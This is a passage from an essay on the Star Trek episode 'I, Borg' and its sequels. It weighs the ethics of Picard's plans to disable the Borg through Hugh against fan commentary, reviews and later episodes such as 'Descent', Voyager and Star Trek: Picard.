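Hugh becomes friendly only after the crew cut him off from the Collective, and the Borg who are still linked to it are as dangerous as before. Lisamarie, another reader commenting under DeCandido's column, asked whether anyone could judge the Borg from Hugh alone, and how she would have felt if he hadn't turned out to be nice.

The best reply is that Hugh changes what the crew know about the harm the plan would do, though not about the danger the Borg pose. Picard and Riker had argued as if no Borg were individuals who could be wronged. Even one counterexample casts doubt on this, and Hugh is an unusually good one because nobody selected him; he was just the drone who survived a crash. If a drone found by chance can become a person within two days, many others probably could too. Picard's recovery was weaker evidence, since he had been a drone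 only briefly and had a whole human life to return to.

That reply leaves open whether the linked drones are already persons whom the Collective suppresses or only have the capacity to become persons. Either way, killing them all is morally far more serious than Picard had assumed. It might still be justified if it were the only way to save everyone else, but he could no longer treat it as curing a disease.

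Hugh's niceness should matter much less than it does on screen. A rude and hostile Hugh who insisted on his own name would be just as much an individual. Eruditorum Press' *Measure of a Non-Human* praises the episode for giving a faceless enemy a face and exposing the short-sightedness of hatred, but adds that it isn't quite as simple as some admirers would like. One complication is that people tend to feel more for a single person they have met than for many they haven't. The crew have met Hugh but not the people the Borg will assimilate next, who have as strong a claim on the crew as he does.

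### The individuality plan

The officers' new idea is still to spread something from Hugh's mind to the rest of the Borg, but this time it is his experience of being an individual. Picard expects the Borg to purge Hugh's memory, but he hopes that before they do, every drone will briefly feel what it is like to be a separate self. He calls this perhaps "the most pernicious program of all". DeCandido thinks the new idea could damage the Borg as much as the figure would, though he considers it more compassionate.

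The plan to spread individuality among the Borg is kinder in one way, because it does not depend on anyone dying. But if it works completely, it will still end the Collective. The Genocide Convention would probably not cover this, since its drafters considered including the destruction of a group's culture and left it out. The drones might also suffer. Hugh had a doctor, a friend and a quiet room while he became an individual, and he was still lonely. Drones who suddenly became individuals aboard a Borg ship would have nobody to explain what was happening to them, and the Enterprise crew make no plans to help.

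No one asks the drones for their consent either. Tyrrell (2021) makes the same complaint about Kathryn Janeway, the captain in the later series *Voyager*, who separates Seven of Nine from the Collective without her informed consent. Asking the drones may be impossible, because a linked drone cannot give an answer of its own until the change has already happened. Doctors face a similar difficulty with unconscious patients, and do what they think the patient would want.

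Hugh's wish to remember his name is only weak evidence that other drones might be glad of the change, because people whose minds have been altered often approve of the result. Hugh also approved of assimilation when he first woke up. A better reason for preferring individuality is that someone with a separate will can still decide to rejoin a collective, as Hugh does, while a linked drone can't decide to leave.

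The crew could have wiped Hugh's memory before sending him back. That would have kept him from carrying anything into the Collective, but it would also have destroyed the self that had just persuaded Picard to spare him. Leaving his memories alone respects what Hugh wants. The new plan also requires it, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision is for his sake.

The offer of asylum is better evidence of the crew's good faith, because if Hugh had accepted it, they would have given up their plan and put the ship in danger. He goes back to protect his friends from the Borg who would come looking for him, so he chooses under pressure, though the pressure comes mainly from the Borg.

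Hugh consents to only part of the crew's plan. He agrees to return to the Borg and risk losing his memories. In Memory Alpha's and DeCandido's accounts of the offer, Picard explains asylum, but neither he nor La Forge mentions the hope that Hugh's sense of self will spread. Hugh therefore doesn't agree to change his people, and he might have had views about it, since he was homesick for them.

Picard had a practical reason not to tell Hugh everything. The Collective would learn whatever Hugh knew as soon as it linked with him, and a warning might have led the Borg to purge his memory sooner or refuse the link. The same reason would have applied to the invasive program. Picard could have told Hugh and accepted the risk, or asked him whether he was willing to go back without knowing everything. He did neither, so Hugh left the ship as a free person who was unknowingly carrying out somebody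 else's plan.

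## What later stories did to Hugh and to the argument

### "Descent"

In "Descent", a two-part story from June and September 1993, the crew learn what resulted from sending Hugh home. Drones attack a remote Federation outpost and kill everyone there. These drones have names and say "I", and one swears to make Riker suffer for killing a comrade. They want to destroy people rather than assimilate them. Hugh was the only Borg the officers had ever known to have a name, so they wonder whether sending him back caused the change.

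In the second part, Riker and Worf find Hugh hiding in caves with a band of followers. According to Memory Alpha's summary of his account, his individuality did spread through his ship, but the drones' voices became discordant and the ship stopped functioning. The Collective then disconnected it and left it adrift. By then the drones would have listened to anyone who could end the confusion. They were found by Lore, Data's android brother, who thinks living beings are obsolete. He promised to remake the drones in his own image, and his experiments left them with severe brain damage.

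The drones under Lore have names but little freedom. When one drone blocks another from hearing his thoughts, Lore persuades him to reopen the link. Shawn Taylor compared Hugh to someone leaving a cult, but the drones who gained individuality from him have joined one. The writers were thinking of a recent example, the Branch Davidians, a Texan sect led by David Koresh.

Hugh is angry with the crew and tells Riker and Worf that they "made it possible for Lore to dominate us", a line quoted on a Memory Alpha discussion page. The charge is partly fair, since the crew had planned no help for the other drones. Hugh still shows the two officers a way into Lore's base because La Forge is a prisoner there, and he tackles Lore as Lore is about to kill Data. Afterwards he tells Picard that his people cannot return to the Collective and have no leader. Picard replies that he isn't sure they lack a leader.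 Jeri Taylor later admitted that the story had so many themes that the writers almost ignored Hugh, who never shares a scene with La Forge.

### An officer's duty

Before anyone knows about Lore, Admiral Alynna Nechayev arrives to take command of the region's defence. She is amazed that Picard let Hugh go, and he explains that he acted on conscience. According to *Descent*, a review posted online between the two parts, she tells him to put the lives of Federation citizens first and "not to wrestle with your conscience". She orders him to take any further chance to destroy the Borg.

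Her argument rests on the job Picard holds. The Federation gives him a powerful ship so that he can protect people who can't protect themselves. A private person who refuses to kill an enemy may bear much of the risk personally, but a captain who refuses puts the risk on strangers who never agreed to it. A reader called oldfan, commenting under DeCandido's *Star Trek* column, compared Picard to a policeman who fails to stop a crime because he sympathises with the criminal. Oldfan thought doctors and bystanders have more room to follow their consciences than an officer does.

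Picard's reasons concerned Hugh and the other drones, but Nechayev talks as if only his peace of mind were at stake. A duty to protect citizens also doesn't permit every way of protecting them. A captain who refused to shoot prisoners would not be neglecting his duty, even if shooting them made his side safer. Nechayev therefore needs to show that destroying the Borg would have been permissible, but she takes this for granted.

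Eruditorum Press' *Till the sun grows cold* dismisses Nechayev more quickly. It describes her as the first admiral the series openly presents as evil, and treats her disapproval as a sign that Picard chose well. That is a reasonable guess about the writers' sympathies, but an unpleasant character can still have a good argument. Nechayev could also have complained about who made the decision. JohnC, another of DeCandido's readers, wondered why the officers hadn't asked Starfleet for instructions, which would have been sensible before deciding whether to destroy a civilisation.

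Picard also has doubts. According to Memory Alpha's *Descent (episode)*, he tells Riker that the moral thing to do may not have been "the right thing to do". The distinction makes sense if he means that he treated Hugh as he should have but may have left everyone else worse off. Riker, who had once supported the invasive program, assures him that letting Hugh go was moral. Picard never gets a chance to obey or defy Nechayev's order in the second part.

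### Responsibility for later deaths

Some viewers have criticized Picard much more strongly than Nechayev did. In a comment on DeCandido's column, a reader called tbor54 held Picard responsible for the death of "every being the Borg kill after this", because he had a chance to stop them and didn't take it.

Bennett, the novelist, replied that the Borg are responsible for the people they kill. He imagined a doctor who saves a drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a nun. The doctor knew this might happen, but in Bennett's view the patient made the choice, and saving him was still right. Tbor54 answered that the doctor knows only of a risk, whereas Picard knew for certain that the Borg were attacking every race they met. Tbor54 thought Picard was more like a pacifist who stands aside while someone kills a child.

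Certainty does make a difference. A doctor who knew that a patient was about to run somebody over would have to act, perhaps by taking his keys or calling the police, but that duty wouldn't extend to killing him in his hospital bed. The pacifist comparison also leaves out the drones who were attacking nobody. Picard's knowledge gave him a strong duty to act against the Borg, but it didn't make every weapon acceptable.

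Bennett also argued that the program would have done no more good. Hugh's individuality reached only some of the Borg, and whatever protected the others from it would presumably have protected them from the program too. The Collective would have lost about the same number of drones either way, but individuality left them alive. The Collective's decision to disconnect Hugh's ship supports him, since it could have disconnected an infected ship just as easily. But it might have noticed the program later, because La Forge and Data designed their figure to escape detection, whereas discordant voices are hard to miss. If the figure had spread undetected for a few weeks, disconnecting one ship might have been too late.

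A reader called bawambi pointed out that if Bennett is right, Picard could be answerable only for what the drones from Hugh's ship did later, because the program wouldn't have stopped any others. That is a much smaller charge, but those drones followed Lore and killed everyone at the outpost. Near their base, the *Enterprise* also finds signs of advanced civilisations with nobody left alive. The deaths easiest to trace to Picard's decision therefore came from the merciful plan. Bennett blames Lore for them, as he blames the drunk driver for the nun.

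Picard knew none of this when he made his choice. Majicou, another reader, argued that if the officers expected the program to reach the whole Collective, they had every reason to expect individuality to spread as far. But they had expected the program to succeed, while Picard only hoped that individuality would spread. To avoid killing the Borg, he accepted a lower chance of stopping them. A reader called ED noted that the program was also dangerous, because a failed attempt at extermination might have convinced the Borg to attack the Federation with far more than a single ship.

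### Later attempts to fight or free the Borg

DeCandido observes that the film *First Contact* (1996) proceeds as if "I, Borg" and "Descent" had never happened. It introduces a Borg Queen, who speaks for the Collective and gives the other characters someone to argue with. Picard is vengeful again. When the Borg overrun his ship, he refuses to abandon it and vows to "make them pay for what they've done" (quoted by Grech in *Star Trek's Picard*). Lily Sloane, a civilian aboard, compares him to Ahab, the captain in *Moby-Dick* whose hunt for a whale destroys his ship, and Picard then gives the order to leave. A reader called kefka complained that Picard never asks whether the crew members the Borg have just assimilated could be stunned and saved later, although his own crew once went to great lengths to save him.

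*Voyager* told a similar story over several seasons through Seven of Nine. Tyrrell contrasts Janeway's offer of redemption to Seven with Picard's description of the Borg as "beyond redemption, beyond reason". But Picard was describing the Borg "in their collective state", which does not rule out redemption for a separated drone like Hugh. The episode "Survival Instinct" (1999) reveals that Seven, like Hugh, had once been stranded by a crash, along with three other drones. The others began to remember their earlier lives. Seven, whom the Borg had taken as a child, had less to remember and insisted that they all remain drones, so a drone that loses its link to the Collective does not always embrace individuality as Hugh did.

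"Child's Play" (2000) comes closest to repeating the original plan. The Borg have destroyed the Brunali's advanced society, and the survivors live by farming but still know much about genetics. As Grech recounts, they engineer a boy, Icheb, to produce a virus from birth and send him out for the Borg to capture. The virus cripples a ship of 5,000 drones and leaves only five young drones alive. The Brunali have a better claim to self-defence than Picard had, because the Borg have already ruined their world, but they use their own child without his consent. When Janeway's officers consider using the virus on the surviving drones, the ship's doctor objects that they are children, and the officers don't use it. The crew later tell Icheb that he may choose to fight the Borg one day, but in his own way.

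"Unimatrix Zero", another two-part story from 2000, is closer to the individuality plan. A few drones carry a rare gene that lets them meet in a shared dream while their bodies regenerate. In the dream they are the people they used to be, but they forget this when they wake. The Queen is hunting them, so they ask for help, and Janeway's crew release a virus that lets them keep their memories after waking. Some of them seize ships and start a civil war. Unlike the drones on Hugh's ship, they can be asked what they want, and they know who they are before they have to act. Freeing them still leads to many deaths. Grech counts more than 75,000 drones killed when the Queen destroys two of her own ships to get rid of a handful of rebels.

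In "Endgame" (2001), an older Janeway who has travelled back in time lets the Queen assimilate her while she is carrying a pathogen. This repeats the plan for Hugh, except that Janeway volunteers. The drones the pathogen kills still have no say. The Borg have not recovered by the final season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2023), when Picard boards a Borg ship on which, according to TV Tropes, most of the drones are dead or powered down. The Queen begins her account of her grievances with Janeway's attack.

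### Drones as hostages

*Hugh Serves as an Important Reminder of Our Capacity for Compassion* (2020), an essay on the official *Star Trek* website, defends Picard for showing compassion to a "solitary soldier who isn't to blame" for everything the Borg have done. *Voyager* treats drones as captives of the Borg, and if they are, the same defence covers nearly all of them. Xopher, a reader of DeCandido's column, concluded that the program would have meant "executing billions of hostages", so anyone who believes the drones are captives must prefer to free them. Kairos, another reader, compared drones to child soldiers and argued that the real enemy is the hive mind that controls them.

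This means Riker could no longer dismiss the drones as combatants, and a rescue would save the Borg's past victims as well as future ones. The duty Nechayev describes would also count against her position, because some drones are Federation citizens.

Seeing the drones as hostages doesn't always rule out killing them. Police sometimes risk hostages' lives when a kidnapper is about to kill more people, and a reader called TBGH would have destroyed the Borg as a last resort, while disconnecting as many drones as possible. But killing every hostage is not a rescue, and Picard had another plan to try.

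The hostage view also makes that plan look less likely to work. A reader called Svenn Diagram objected that if every drone was once an individual, the Borg must already know how to deal with individuality. NullNix suggested that assimilation first suppresses a person's sense of self and that contact with the Collective then keeps it suppressed. Hugh could have escaped this because he returned with a new self that assimilation had never suppressed. Even so, the Borg contained the disturbance by giving up one ship.

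### Whether Hugh weakened the Borg

DeCandido has mixed feelings about "I, Borg" because of what he calls "the defanging of the Borg". After Hugh, he argues, viewers could no longer think of drones as entirely evil, which made for more interesting stories but worse villains. The Borg also became easier to write about, so they appeared more often and, as Moore had feared, seemed less unstoppable. He doesn't hold the episode responsible for what later writers did.

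According to Memory Alpha, Michael Piller acknowledged that some fans thought "I, Borg" had "betrayed the vision of the Borg" by making them too human. He defended the episode by saying that stories in which people come to understand an enemy have "a huge impact". That is a good reason to have made it, though it doesn't show that the Borg were as frightening afterwards.

According to the *Descent* review, two things had set the Borg apart, their shared mind and their overwhelming power, and "Descent" took away both. Its drones don't even adapt to the crew's weapons. "I, Borg" cuts only one drone off from the shared mind and leaves the Borg so powerful that the *Enterprise* has to hide from even a scout ship. Jeri Taylor believed that after Hugh the Borg could not be used simply as villains, but *First Contact* used them that way three years after "Descent" by ignoring him. The Borg's repeated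 defeats in *Voyager* probably did more to weaken them as villains than Hugh's friendship with La Forge did.

Hugh may even have made the Borg more disturbing. AnemoneFlynn, one of DeCandido's readers, found the tragedy much bigger once she could imagine the thoughts and desires that the Collective was suppressing in each drone. Eruditorum Press argues that the Borg of "Descent" are more dangerous than ever because they have assimilated individuality and turned it into a weapon. Hugh's account doesn't support this, because in it the Collective got rid of the individuals and Lore made use of them.

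### Hugh's later life

Hugh returns in *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), set about thirty years later. According to Memory Alpha, he is now a Federation citizen with most of his implants removed, and he still uses the name La Forge gave him. He directs the Borg Reclamation Project aboard the Artifact, a derelict Borg ship controlled by the Federation's Romulan rivals. There he helps former drones, known as xBs, rebuild their lives after losing their implants. He says they have become the most despised people in the galaxy. Others treat them as property to exploit or hazards to lock away, much as the *Enterprise* crew first treated him.

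When Picard comes to the Artifact in search of a young android named Soji, Hugh shows him the project, hoping that Picard, also a former drone, will speak up for the xBs. He then helps Picard and Soji escape. Narissa, a Romulan agent, has xBs executed in front of Hugh when he refuses to reveal where Picard has gone. Hugh decides to take the Artifact from the Romulans, and Narissa kills him with a thrown knife. Before he dies, he thanks Elnor, Picard's young protector, for letting him be a "hopeful fool" again.

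Del Arco had imagined that Hugh spent the intervening years caring for the drones freed in "Descent" and took the post on the Artifact to protect others like them. Del Arco learned of Hugh's death only when he read the script. He regretted that Hugh never asked about La Forge and that the series had no stories about Hugh and Seven together.

The video game *Star Trek Online* had already given Hugh a different future as a leader of the Cooperative, a group of former drones who free others and let them decide what to do next, even if they want to return to the Collective. The game's makers removed him after his death in *Picard* but brought him back in February 2025 in the mission "Axiom", with Del Arco voicing him. In the game, Hugh is alive in 2412 and still runs the Reclamation Project.
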